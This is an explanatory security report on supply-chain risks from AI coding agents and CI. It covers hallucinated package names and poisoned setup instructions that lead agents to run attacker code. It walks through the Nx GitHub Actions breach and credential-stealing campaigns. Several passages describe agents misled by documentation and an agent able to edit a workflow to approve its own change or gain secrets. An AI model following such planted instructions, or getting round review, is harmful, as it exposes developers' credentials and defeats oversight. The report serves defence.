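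Of the 2,282 invented package names that Churilov checked, people registered only 25 within about six months. One of these had contained malware, which npm removed. He didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep the names from attackers. His list of shared names had been public by accident for those six months, but the names on it were registered no more often than the rest. More worryingly, the models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware in the past.

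Security researchers have registered invented package names to see who would install them. Lanyado put an empty package on PyPI under one such name, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to DZone. Alibaba had copied the mistaken instruction to install it into the documentation of one of its public projects.

In a later case, the mistake spread through instructions for agents. In October 2025 a developer added 47 AI-written skills to a public repository, and at least two of them told agents to run a package called react-codeshift. The model had apparently merged the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* reports that by January 2026 people had copied the instruction into 237 repositories, mostly by copying the whole original repository. One person had translated it into Japanese. Eriksen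 registered a harmless package under the name and saw one to four downloads a day after an initial burst from automatic scanners. He attributes these daily downloads to agents following the skill, which is plausible, but download counts don't show who or what requested a package.

Criminals may have used the same method in PhantomRaven, a campaign of 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 installations. Koi Security, which discovered it in October 2025, reported that the packages stole npm tokens, GitHub credentials and secrets from CI services. Some had names that a model might well invent, such as "unused-imports" in place of the real "eslint-plugin-unused-imports". Koi Security says victims had followed AI recommendations, but a person who forgets the prefix would make the same mistake, so the names alone don't prove that AI was involved. Endor Labs later traced the campaign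 through four waves, all with malware that worked the same way.

Agents may check a package's source even less carefully than its name. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* found that agents following a project's documentation installed packages from untrusted registries almost every time. An attacker who can write the documentation therefore gains little from a convincing package name. The paper also notes that a person typing an installation command has a chance to notice an odd name or address, which is lost when an agent runs the command.

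### What package managers block by default

Each PhantomRaven package had a dependency that npm downloaded from the attacker's own server, and an installation hook in that dependency ran the malware. The packages themselves looked harmless, and npm's website showed them as having no dependencies. npm 12 blocks installation hooks and dependencies from outside web addresses unless the project allows them. It also blocks dependencies from Git repositories, which GitHub says could previously run code even if the developer had turned hooks off. Finally, it blocks the automatic compiling of packages that contain C or C++ code, which could run commands even in a package without a hook.

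pnpm, an alternative package manager for JavaScript, had stopped running dependencies' hooks in January 2025, a year and a half before npm. Since April 2026 it has also waited 24 hours by default before installing a newly published version, according to Robert. npm offers a similar delay but leaves it off. The change has not reached every language. As of July 2026, *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* still described Python's standard installer, pip, as running packages' set-up code during installation.

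Durnas calls the new default the most useful change npm could make, and it would have stopped the hook in the malicious Nx packages. But npm 12 blocks only the hooks of dependencies, so scripts in the project's own package.json, which an agent may have written, still run. Approvals are also a weak point, because some packages don't work without their hooks and npm's manual describes an option that approves all of them at once. A developer or an agent trying to fix a broken build may well use it.

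The largest opening for attackers is the package's ordinary code, which runs as soon as a program imports it. After attackers put a malicious hook in the JavaScript package eslint-scope in 2018, npm warned that if it removed hooks, attackers would move their payloads into code that developers would probably run straight after installing the package.

On 14 July 2026, a week after the release of npm 12, an intruder published five malicious versions of packages from AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing how programs exchange messages. Microsoft (2026) reported that the malicious code started when a program imported the package, not through an installation hook, so it could run on developers' machines, on CI runners and in production. It installed a program that could take commands from the intruder, who had switched off its credential-stealing functions in this version. The packages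 carried valid certificates of origin because the intruder had published them through the project's real release process.

OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes another campaign that used no installation hooks. Instead, the attacker told developers in the documentation to load the package. The attacker published more than 700 packages in 48 hours, with names that looked either AI-invented or randomly misspelt.

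Blocking hooks is still worthwhile because a hook runs on every machine that installs the package, even if the program never uses the package there, whereas malicious code inside a package runs only when something imports it. A waiting period before installing new releases can prevent some of the remaining attacks. Microsoft identified the AsyncAPI attack on the day it happened, so developers whose package manager waited 24 hours would probably have heard about it in time. Waiting helps less against malware that goes unnoticed for longer, such as PhantomRaven, which researchers found in October 2025, about two months after it began.

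### Settings that run when a project opens

Package managers have no control over programs that start when a developer opens a project. These include Visual Studio Code tasks and hooks in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. A hook runs an action at a set point in the agent's work, such as the start of a session. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes three malicious npm packages that installed Claude Code hooks that ran each time the developer reopened an infected project.

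Codex now asks the user to review each hook and asks again if the hook's definition changes, but somebody could alter a script that the hook refers to without triggering a new review. Datadog Security Labs also found ways to run code without declaring a hook at all. In Codex, a project's settings can list local helper programs that give the agent extra tools, and Codex started these as soon as the user had trusted the project. In Claude Code, the settings could change where the computer looks for programs, so when Claude Code called Git at startup to gather information about the project, it ran a file from the project instead. In both cases the code ran before the user had typed a request and without any involvement from the model.

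The Miasma worm connected its malicious program to seven tools at once, according to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*. Four were editors or coding agents (Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and Visual Studio Code), and three were package managers for JavaScript, PHP and Ruby.

Datadog Security Labs advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its set-up script. Like Microsoft, it also advises keeping unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment. This is good advice for a stranger's project but awkward for a team's own, which developers open every day on laptops that hold their credentials. If the team's AI agent adds a settings file and a colleague approves it as routine, the commands in it may run on every other developer's laptop once they fetch the latest version.

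An attacker may not need special settings if the agent will follow ordinary set-up instructions. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, written for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems. They built a project that looked normal and asked Claude Code to get it running. The agent installed the dependencies and tried to use the program, which stopped with an error message that it needed a set-up step first. When the agent ran that step, a script fetched what looked like a configuration value from the domain name system (DNS) and executed it as a command. This gave the researchers remote control of the machine with the developer's own rights, while the developer saw two lines of routine output.

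Hall and Engelbrecht stress that the repository contained no malicious code, so neither a scanner nor a human reviewer could have found the payload. They are right about the payload, but the repository did contain the script that downloaded a value and executed it. A careful reviewer could have objected to that step without knowing what it would fetch. In xz, by contrast, the payload was in the repository and the activating script was outside it. Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration is also a single case, and they don't say how often the agent would have stopped or whether other agents would have behaved differently.

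*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* cites measurements of attacks on coding agents. Strong defences stopped every attempt when researchers openly instructed the agents to do something harmful. When the researchers hid the same payload in documentation that the agents reused, it got through in 11.6% to 33.5% of attempts.

Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user everything a set-up command will run, including the contents of any scripts and anything those scripts download. For this to work, the agent would have to run the same copy it had shown, because the attacker in their demonstration could replace the command at any time by editing one record on a server, without changing the repository.

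## How CI gives credentials to the code it runs

Malicious code on a developer's laptop can take whatever credentials the developer happens to keep there, whereas a CI runner has credentials that the team supplied on purpose, because jobs need them to publish packages or deploy websites. How many of these an AI-written file can use depends on what started the run, where the change came from, and which copy of the workflow file GitHub used.

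### One run, step by step

An event such as a push, a new pull request or a comment starts a run. By default, anyone with write access to a repository can start its workflows, as GitHub (2026) noted when it introduced a way to change this.

Each branch has its own copy of the workflow files. For a push, GitHub uses the copy in the pushed commit. For an ordinary pull request, it uses the copy in a temporary merge commit, which combines the proposed change with the branch it would merge into, according to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*. So when the shop's agent opens its pull request, GitHub runs the agent's version of the workflow.

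GitHub then issues the job a token for the repository. In GitHub Actions' early years, this token could read and write almost everything in the repository. Houwing (2026) recounts in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that GitHub made it read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. Owners of older ones had to opt in. The default also applies only if the workflow file doesn't set its own permissions, so an edit to that file on a branch inside the repository can give the token write access. The default is therefore a good safeguard against carelessly written workflows but a weak one against a malicious edit.

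The job also receives the secrets its workflow references if the pull request comes from a branch of the same repository. RunsOn, which sells runners for GitHub Actions, explains that GitHub allows this because the author already has write access. Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating dependencies, also works on branches inside the repository, but its pull-request runs get a read-only token and only a separate set of secrets. GitHub doesn't limit an agent this way when it pushes under a developer's account, because its pushes look the same as the developer's own.

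The steps in a job share a machine. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which explains how GitHub secures agents in CI, describes everything in a job as one trust domain by default, with credentials in environment variables and files that every process on the machine can see. A workflow can reduce the exposure by passing a secret to only one step, but no firm barrier separates that step from the others.

Finally, the job always sends back logs and a pass or fail status, and with a write token it can also add commits, post comments or alter releases. Workflows could once approve pull requests by default, and their approval satisfied a rule that required an approval. According to Houwing, GitHub added a setting to prevent this in 2022 but left approvals enabled to avoid breaking existing workflows. GitHub (2022) later extended the setting to cover creating pull requests. If a repository still lets workflows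 create and approve pull requests, an agent that can edit a workflow could use it to approve the agent's own change.

A job with a read-only token and no secrets could still do damage through the cache, a store of downloaded packages and build results that later runs reuse. In 2024 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that such a job could plant malicious files in the cache, and that a release workflow with stronger credentials would then load them. In June 2026 GitHub made the shared cache read-only for less trusted triggers.

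### Pull requests from outside

Someone who opens a pull request from a fork may have no rights in the repository, yet can change both the program and the workflow that tests it. If GitHub ran that workflow with the team's secrets, anyone with a GitHub account could write a workflow that leaked them. GitHub therefore gives these runs a read-only token and normally no secrets. It also holds some of them for approval, which it says is to guard against abuse of its computing time. Administrators of private repositories can let runs from forks have secrets and write tokens.

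This made some useful chores impossible, such as automatically labelling outsiders' pull requests. In 2020 GitHub added another trigger, pull_request_target, for these chores. It gives the job access to secrets and a token that can write, but GitHub takes the workflow file from the repository's default branch, not the pull request. Unless the workflow specifies otherwise, the standard step for fetching code, actions/checkout, also fetches the default branch, so none of the outsider's code runs.

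Until December 2025, GitHub took the workflow from the branch the pull request targeted. Attackers could therefore exploit a faulty workflow on a neglected branch even after maintainers had fixed it on the default branch, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025).

The trigger becomes dangerous when a workflow fetches the outsider's code and runs it. Developers often do this to test outside contributions using a secret, such as one for a private package registry. They add a line that makes the checkout step fetch the pull request's code. Fetching it does no harm, but the next step runs the outsider's tests or build script with the team's credentials. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", and attackers used it against Nx in 2025.

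Fiedler and Larson (2026) write in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* that the maintainers who fell victim were not careless, since the unsafe workflow differs from the safe one by a single line. An agent asked to find out why tests failed for outside contributors could easily make the same edit. It could switch the trigger and add the line, and the tests would pass.

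Workflows that start when someone posts a comment carry the same risk, because they also run with secrets. A workflow can be vulnerable even if it fetches no code. If it pastes a comment or a pull request's title into a shell command, an attacker can write text that the shell runs as another command. Datadog's *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow open to this kind of injection or to a dangerous trigger. Many of these weaknesses may be hard to exploit.

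In June 2026, GitHub released a version of the checkout step that blocks fetching code from a fork in the most common forms of pwn request, and in July it extended the block to older supported versions (GitHub, 2026). Workflows that follow a major version received the change automatically, but those that named an exact version or commit, as security advice usually recommends, had to be updated first. The block doesn't apply to workflows triggered by comments or to code that a workflow downloads by other means.

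GitHub's other change was to block pull_request_target by default in public repositories, unless an administrator allows it. Private repositories keep the old behaviour. Runs under this trigger start without anyone's approval (The Hacker News, 2026), so without the block maintainers have no chance to look at the pull request first. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) set the start for December 2, a month later than first planned, after two trial periods of two hours each.

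The table compares the usual arrangements.

| Source of the change | Workflow file used | Token | Secrets | Approval before the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, ordinary trigger | The pull request's version | Read-only | None | For some contributors, depending on settings |
| Fork, pull_request_target | The default branch's version | Can write | Those the workflow includes | None |
| Branch in the same repository | The pull request's version | As the workflow or default setting allows | Those the workflow includes | None |
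| Copilot's branch | The pull request's version | As above | As above | Yes, unless an administrator turns it off |

The shop's agent falls in the third row. It can rewrite the workflow, have the new version run immediately, and use the shop's secrets in that run.

### Why the workflow file outranks the files it calls

A workflow file determines which other code runs and with what permissions. A bad test can use only the permissions of the job that runs it, but a bad edit to the workflow can expand those permissions for every test in the job.

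Suppose the shop's tests run with a read-only token and no secrets. The agent writes a test that needs to contact a cloud service, so it adds a cloud key to the job. The edit is two lines long and may have been made in good faith, but now every other test in the job can read the key, as can every package those tests import. A colleague who reviews a new test next month won't see from the change that the test can read the key, because the key was added to the workflow in an earlier pull request.

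A policy that puts all tests in a low risk tier assumes that tests run without access to secrets. The easiest way to ensure this is to run tests in a job that has no secrets and deploy from another job on a separate runner. GitHub recommends this kind of separation for outside pull requests. It adds that the privileged workflow must treat any files it receives from the other one as untrusted, since running a program that the test job produced would again give untrusted code access to credentials.

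Workflows also call actions, which are ready-made steps that other people publish and that run with the job's rights. A workflow usually names an action by a version tag. The publisher, or an intruder who has stolen the publisher's credentials, can move that tag to different code. Pinning the action to an exact commit prevents this, but Datadog found that 71% of organisations never did so for any action. A pinned action can still call other actions that are not pinned.

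GitHub made lockfiles generally available for workflows in October 2026 (GitHub, 2026). A lockfile records the exact commit of each action, including actions that other actions call, and administrators can require one. Lockfiles limit which outside code runs but not what that code can do.

### GitHub's approval rules for AI-written changes

GitHub treats Copilot much like an outside contributor, so by default someone with write access has to approve its workflow runs. Copilot can push to only one branch for each task and cannot merge its own pull requests. GitHub says that if a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count. Without this rule, one employee could request a change and approve it without anyone else seeing it.

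Approving each run takes time and delays CI test results. In March 2026 GitHub gave repository administrators a setting that lets Copilot's workflows run without approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* presents this as a way to work faster despite the risks. In its instructions for the setting, GitHub warns that unreviewed code from Copilot may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. The setting is much safer when the repository's pull-request workflows have read-only tokens and no secrets.

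These rules apply to Copilot's own account. Other agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, often run on a developer's laptop and push with the developer's credentials, so GitHub treats their changes as the developer's. A team that wants different rules for such an agent can give it a separate account.

A separate account is useful with GitHub's new execution rules, which became generally available in September 2026. Administrators can list which users, roles and apps, including Copilot, may start workflows and on which events, and GitHub checks the list before each run. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*, gives the example of limiting the deployment workflow to a named group while leaving the test workflows open to everyone. GitHub says the rules address attacks in which someone edits a workflow file to run malicious code. They block this only if the attacker's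 account is not on the list, so they would not stop a hijacked agent using an approved developer's account.

Workflows can open pull requests, for instance to update generated files. GitHub used to run no CI on these, so a team could accidentally merge an untested one. Since June 2026, a person with write access can approve a CI run on them, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026).

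In July 2026 GitHub began automatically holding runs it identifies as potentially malicious, but only in public repositories, in response to attacks that used stolen credentials to push harmful workflows. Someone with write access must approve the run from a logged-in web session, so a stolen access token alone should not be enough to approve it (GitHub, 2026). GitHub hasn't disclosed how it identifies these runs or how often it is wrong (TechRepublic, *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*, 2026). TechRepublic advises reviewers to check who started the run, what changed in the workflow folder, which permissions the run requests, and whether it downloads unfamiliar code.

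Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's AI code reviewer give approvals that count towards those a GitHub repository requires before merging. The option is off by default, and administrators can choose which file paths it covers, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). A team can use this to set simple risk tiers, for example by letting Copilot approve changes to documentation but not to workflows.

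### Limiting privilege and adding review

A CI control can limit what code can do, add a human review, or both. Privilege limits work even if the reviewer misses something, but they can also block legitimate work. Review can catch problems that permission settings cannot, such as malicious code in a release, but only if the reviewer pays attention.

Microsoft's *Control access and usage of actions in your enterprise* recommends the read-only token setting for most cases. This setting limits privilege but does not affect secrets, so a publishing token stored as a secret can do just as much harm in a job with a read-only token.

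Short-lived publishing credentials reduce that danger. With trusted publishing, a package registry such as npm accepts releases from a particular workflow in a particular repository. The job proves its identity to the registry and gets a temporary credential, so there is no long-lived token to steal and use later. However, code inside the release job can still publish while the job runs. The AsyncAPI intruder released malicious packages through the project's real release process. With npm's staged publishing, which GitHub introduced in May 2026, a maintainer who opts in must approve each new version with a second authentication factor before users can install it.

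Deployment environments, which are named destinations such as "production" with their own secrets, can do both. Besides requiring a reviewer's approval, the team can limit an environment to certain branches. Since December 2025, GitHub has checked this limit against the reference the workflow runs on, which for an ordinary pull request is the temporary merge commit. These pull-request runs therefore can't use an environment limited to the main branch. If the shop's agent edited the workflow to request the production secrets, GitHub would refuse, because the limit is in the repository's settings and not in a file the agent can edit.

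The shop could add a code-owner rule that requires a security engineer to approve changes to the workflow folder before they are merged. GitHub reads the list of code owners from the pull request's target branch, so editing the list in a pull request doesn't remove that pull request's required reviewer. But like any check before merging, the rule can't stop an edited workflow on an internal branch from stealing a secret, because the workflow can run before the review. The rule also doesn't cover the scripts and tests that the workflow calls, unless the team lists those too.

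| Control | Limits privilege or adds review | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only default token | Limits privilege | The workflow file can ask for more |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Limits privilege | Code in the release job can still publish |
| Staged publishing on npm | Adds review before release | Maintainers have to opt in |
| Environment with a reviewer and branch limit | Both | Secrets stored for the whole repository stay available to other jobs |
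| Code-owner rule for workflows | Adds review before merge | The workflow may already have run |
| Approval of Copilot's runs | Adds review before the run | Doesn't cover agents that use a developer's account |
| Hold on suspicious runs | Adds review before the run | Public repositories only; unknown accuracy |
| Rules on who and what can start workflows | Limits privilege | An approved account may be under an attacker's control |

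GitHub relies most on limiting privilege when the agent itself runs inside CI. Its Agentic Workflows feature, which became generally available in October 2026, lets teams run agents such as Claude, Codex and Copilot in a workflow, for example to fix documentation. GitHub designed it assuming that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent runs in its own container with restricted internet access and never has the key for the language model, which is kept in a separate container. The agent can only propose changes. After it stops, other software checks their type and number and removes any secrets before GitHub carries them out. For example, a team might allow three new pull requests per run and no other changes.

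These protections don't cover write permissions that a team grants the workflow directly, or custom jobs that the team adds, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). When a team runs code from the agent's pull requests in another workflow, that code also has that workflow's permissions, as any other code would.

GitLab, another hosting service with its own CI, has a similar model but handles forks differently. It normally runs an outsider's pipeline (a set of CI jobs) in the outsider's own copy of the project, where the original project's secrets are not available. Members of the original project can run the pipeline in that project instead, but GitLab warns them to check the code first. GitLab also lets a team mark secrets as protected, which generally limits them to pipelines on protected branches and tags. An agent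 that can push only to unprotected branches then cannot obtain those secrets by editing the CI file. The agent's pipelines can still access any unprotected secrets, as on GitHub.

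## Public cases of secrets exposed through CI

In August 2025, an attacker stole the npm publishing token of Nx, a build tool with about six million installations a week. The attacker got in through a workflow that Nx had merged three days earlier and that an AI agent appears to have written. In October and November 2026, attackers planted secret-stealing code in tens of thousands of other repositories. They used stolen accounts, so they didn't need a flaw in human- or AI-written code.

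### How an attacker reached Nx's publishing token

CIRCL's *MAL 2025 41440* reprints Nx's security advisory, which includes an hour-by-hour timeline. On the afternoon of 21 August, the Nx team merged a workflow that checked whether pull-request titles followed the project's format. The workflow ran whenever somebody opened or edited a pull request and printed the title by pasting it into a shell command. Anyone could make the runner execute a command by writing it in the title.

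Six hours later, a post on X pointed out the flaw. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)*, a copy of the advisory with its links intact, shows that the post came from the account of Adnan Khan, who had demonstrated the cache attack in 2024. The team noticed the post the next day and removed the workflow from the main branch within half an hour. The team didn't expect the flaw to expose any secrets, because the workflow used none.

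The attack came two days after that. *S1ngularity*, written by Strumpflohner on behalf of Nx, explains that the attacker opened a pull request with a command in its title. The command took the job's repository token, which had write access. The attacker used this token to create a branch where a malicious script replaced one of Nx's CI scripts, then started the publishing workflow on that branch. The workflow had the npm token, and the script sent it to an outside address. The attacker then deleted the branch and the record of the run. According to the timeline, the attacker deleted the run seven minutes after opening the pull request.

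Nobody at Nx noticed, and on the evening of 26 August the attacker used the npm token to publish eight malicious versions of the main package and versions of seven related packages. An installation hook in these packages searched the user's computer for credentials and posted them to a public repository under the user's GitHub account. It also tried to use AI tools on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini, to list files worth searching. Some victims had no project that used Nx but were affected when they opened Visual Studio Code, because their Nx extension installed the latest version of the package to check its version number.

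A user reported the problem on GitHub two hours after the first malicious release, and a team member saw the report an hour and a half later. npm removed most of the packages four hours and twelve minutes after the first release, and two of the related packages the next morning.

### Evidence that AI wrote the workflow

The attribution to AI comes from *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack* (Houwing, 2025), which quotes the line "Generated with Claude Code" and says the workflow "looks like" the work of AI. Claude Code normally adds a line like this to its commits and pull requests. Houwing doesn't say where he found it. The advisory links to the pull request that introduced the workflow, number 32458, but neither the advisory nor Strumpflohner mentions AI as the author.

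AI authorship is therefore likely, but Nx has not confirmed it. The line also doesn't show how much of the file a person wrote or changed. If the agent did write the flaw that the attacker exploited, it was probably an honest mistake. Developers made the same mistake before coding agents existed, and a single case can't show whether agents make it more often.

### The conditions behind the theft

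Nx's workflow used the pull_request_target trigger, so a command hidden in a pull request title ran with rights in the project's own repository. The same command would have done little harm under the ordinary pull_request trigger.

The repository token had write access because Nx's repository was older than GitHub's read-only default and still had the original read-write setting. Houwing argues that a read-only default would have stopped the attacker from starting the publishing workflow.

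That workflow published official releases and nightly test versions, and team members could start it by hand to publish a test version of a pull request. The manual option also let any program with a suitable token start it on any branch, using that branch's files. Nx had restricted the publishing job to runs in its own repository, which prevented it from running in forks but did not stop an attacker who already had a token for that repository.

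Houwing adds a condition that Strumpflohner doesn't list. Nx had stored the npm token as a secret for the whole repository, so workflows on every branch could use it without anyone's approval. The workflow also gave the token to the entire publishing job instead of the one step that needed it, so any build script the job called could have stolen it, even if nobody had changed the workflow file.

| Condition | What it gave the attacker | What would have removed it |
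|---|---|---|
| Title pasted into a shell command | A way to run commands | Passing the title to the script as data |
| pull_request_target trigger | Rights in Nx's repository, from an outside pull request | The ordinary pull-request trigger |
| Read-write default token | The power to create branches and start other workflows | A read-only default, or narrower permissions in the workflow file |
| Copies of the workflow on old branches | A way in after the team had fixed the main branch | Updating or deleting every such branch |
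| Publishing workflow with a manual start | The attacker's script running beside the npm token | A separate workflow, without the token, for test versions |
| npm token stored for the whole repository | Access to the token from any branch | A deployment environment limited to the main branch, or no long-lived token |

Nx had branch protection, which restricts who can change important branches and how. It stopped the attacker from writing to the main branch, but the attacker didn't need to, because the publishing workflow would run on any branch.

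### Why fixing the main branch was not enough

In August 2025, GitHub still ran pull_request_target workflows from the branch that the pull request targeted. Nx had removed the faulty workflow from its main branch but not from older ones, and the team believes the attacker aimed the pull request at one of those. The team reached this conclusion by reproducing the attack on 27 August, the day after the malicious releases, and then updated the outdated branches.

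GitHub Security Lab, GitHub's security research group, reported that the clean-up had missed two branches that still contained the faulty workflow. The researchers judged the impact to be limited because Nx by then required a second authentication factor to publish packages. The flaw could still let a stranger run code with rights in the repository, but that code could no longer publish a package by itself.

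A clean scan had also falsely reassured the team. Seven minutes after removing the workflow from the main branch, the team turned on CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security flaws in code, which reported nothing critical. Houwing says GitHub's scanning would have detected the injection, but only if the team had enabled it for workflow files, which it doesn't check by default. A scan of the main branch after the removal couldn't find the deleted workflow or show whether older branches still contained it.

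GitHub closed this route in December 2025, when it began taking such workflows only from the default branch. The default block scheduled for December 2026 would also stop a workflow like Nx's, unless an administrator had allowed the trigger. The safer checkout step of June 2026 would not have helped, because the attacker's command was in the title and the workflow could run it without fetching outside code.

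### What Nx changed

The attacker stole an npm token on Sunday and published with it on Tuesday. Nx has since stopped using npm tokens and moved to trusted publishing, so an attacker can no longer steal one and use it later. GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials from CI the "number one thing" a team can do to disrupt such attacks.

Trusted publishing alone might not have been enough. The attacker ran altered code inside the publishing workflow, and code there can publish even with trusted publishing, as the AsyncAPI attack later showed. Nx's other main change addresses this by requiring a person to approve every release with a second authentication factor.

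The team also began requiring approval before CI runs on any outside contributor's pull request, instead of only on those from first-time contributors. Houwing suggests this step might have exposed the attack. But GitHub doesn't hold pull_request_target runs for approval, so the new rule protects Nx only if its workflows avoid that trigger.

Finally, Nx changed its tools to check for a provenance certificate, which shows where a package came from, before they run the latest version. The malicious versions had none, which helped the team conclude that they hadn't come from its normal release process. npm doesn't reject packages without a certificate, so people could install these versions anyway.

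### Owner approval and limits on privilege

Strumpflohner writes that Nx already required explicit approval from at least one code owner for every pull request, and that the company had frequent security audits. If the team followed that rule, at least one code owner approved the faulty workflow.

A better-informed reviewer could have caught the flaw, since Khan posted about it about six hours after the merge. Houwing believes that nobody involved knew the trigger was dangerous and that no tool warned them. Nx's rule ensured that someone responsible for the files approved the change, but not that this person knew much about CI security. Sending all workflow changes to a specialist, or requiring a scan before merging, might have caught it.

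It would have had to apply to every workflow, however minor. A title checker looks routine, and a reviewer ranking changes by apparent importance would probably have put it near the bottom. Even after Khan's warning, the team judged the workflow by the secrets it used and overlooked the repository token, which GitHub gives to every job.

The rest of the attack involved no code review. The malicious script ran on a branch that the attacker created and deleted within minutes, and it didn't need to be merged. Code owners approve changes to protected branches, so they would not have seen it. A read-only token or a publishing secret limited to the main branch could have stopped the attack even though the reviewer had missed the flaw. Strumpflohner similarly accepts that reviews will sometimes miss things and writes that "the impact must be limited even in those cases".

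Limits on privilege also depend on people. Apparently nobody at Nx knew that the safer default GitHub introduced in 2023 didn't apply to older repositories. But a team can choose most of these settings once and check them occasionally, while reviewers have to be right about every new pull request.

The Nx case is stronger evidence for limiting privilege than against owner approval. It shows that approval can fail, but not how often, because there is no incident to report when an owner rejects a dangerous workflow.

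### The wfx-loot campaign

On 10 November 2026, an attacker began using a large collection of stolen GitHub tokens to steal CI secrets. The security company Aikido named the campaign wfx-loot, after the attacker's labels for the malware and the stolen data. Zorz (2026) reports in *Check your GitHub repos* that Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 repositories where the attacker had opened a pull request. In 10,431 cases, the account's owner didn't own the repository and had access only as a collaborator or organisation member.

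These pull requests appeared to update documentation and were harmless, but they confirmed that a token could write to the repository. In some repositories, the attacker then added a script of about 1,500 lines that collected secrets, cloud credentials and tokens for AI services. The attacker then reverted the change and deleted the run and its logs, usually within a minute. Often the only trace was a missing number in the list of workflow runs.

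Aikido counted at least 1,835 repositories where the script ran, about 3% of those probed, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. The attacker added the script to an existing workflow, an npm installation hook, or a new workflow on a temporary branch. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* reports that some copies were in ordinary shell scripts that CI already ran, including one in a tests folder, so a team that watched only its workflow files would have missed them.

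Revoking the stolen secrets doesn't fully undo the damage. The script also tried to change victims' Amazon and Microsoft cloud accounts so that the attacker could return even after the victims had replaced every credential. Victims also have to find and remove any changes it made.

### Whether branch protection explains the gap

The attacker could write to more than 60,000 repositories but is known to have run the script in fewer than 2,000. Branch protection may be one reason, since many teams forbid direct changes to their main branch, but no published analysis measures how many repositories it protected.

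StepSecurity comes closest to an explanation, saying the attacker pushed the script only where the token's permissions and "the repository's setup" let it run. That setup could include branch protection or whether the repository used GitHub Actions. Many of the repositories may have been old personal projects with no workflows and nothing worth stealing.

Branch protection also may not account for most of the gap. A workflow can run on a temporary branch without changing the main branch. According to Zorz, the script forged passing status checks to satisfy branch protection rules. Bailey (2026) reports in *wfx-loot* that some stolen tokens belonged to automated accounts allowed to bypass those rules, so ordinary review didn't stop them.

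The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Aikido's count is a minimum, made in the first days of a campaign that was still running, while the attacker was deleting the evidence. Zorz notes that the script had settings for private repositories, where outside researchers can't see what happened. StepSecurity says thousands of repositories received the script but gives no exact figure.

### The October campaigns

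Two other campaigns had used stolen accounts in a similar way a few weeks before. GhostAction first appeared in September 2025, when it took 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories, and it returned a year later on a larger scale. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) cites the security company Socket's finding that more than 500 accounts committed the malicious workflow between 7 and 9 October. The attacker disguised the workflow as a security audit and added it directly to default branches under the victims' names. One account added it to 318 repositories in 16 minutes, too quickly for anyone to review the changes.

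The other campaign, Gheist, put its workflow on new branches. IntelFusions' *Hackers plant secret-dumping code in 13,500 GitHub branches* (2026) summarises research by the security company Wiz, which found more than 13,500 such branches from over 850 compromised accounts. The workflow printed the repository's secrets in disguised form to its own log, which the attacker downloaded through GitHub. A firewall on the runner would not have detected the theft, because the runner never contacted an outside server.

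Gheist provides the best evidence so far that GitHub's hold on suspicious runs works. Every run Wiz checked in public repositories was still waiting for approval, so the malicious code had not executed. The hold does not cover private repositories, and Wiz found that runs had finished in some of them.

The same hold might explain part of the wfx-loot gap, but no analysis of that campaign includes this explanation. The hold clearly didn't stop every run. Gheist added a new workflow with the same name each time, whereas wfx-loot often altered files that CI already used. Those changes may be harder to recognise as malicious, but this is a guess.

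Zorz reports that GhostAction's victims were significantly more likely than other accounts to become victims of wfx-loot, and that wfx-loot's script also appeared in GhostAction's own workflow files in over 100 repositories. Aikido nevertheless thinks different people were behind the two campaigns, and Wiz considers Gheist separate from GhostAction.

| Case | How the attacker got in | Where the malicious CI code was | Known extent |
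|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Flaw in a workflow that AI probably wrote | A branch the attacker created | One npm token, then malicious packages for about four hours |
| GhostAction, October 2026 | Stolen accounts | Default branches | Tens of thousands of repositories received the workflow |
| Gheist, September–October 2026 | Stolen tokens | New branches | More than 13,500 branches; the public runs that Wiz checked never executed |
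| wfx-loot, November 2026 | Stolen tokens | Main and temporary branches | At least 1,835 repositories ran the script |

### Stolen accounts and AI agents

Only the Nx case provides evidence about weaknesses in AI-written code. In the other three, the attackers supplied the malicious files and used valid credentials, and no published analysis traces the theft to AI-written code. Reviewing AI-written changes more carefully would not have prevented these three attacks, so their much larger numbers are not evidence that AI-written workflows are dangerous.

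Wiz recommends measures that work regardless of who wrote the code, including short-lived tokens instead of personal ones, cloud logins that accept only runs from protected branches, and a required reviewer for production environments. The reviewer matters because a later version of Gheist also collected secrets stored in deployment environments. Moving a publishing token into an environment, as Houwing advised after the Nx attack, gives little protection unless the team also limits who or what can use it.

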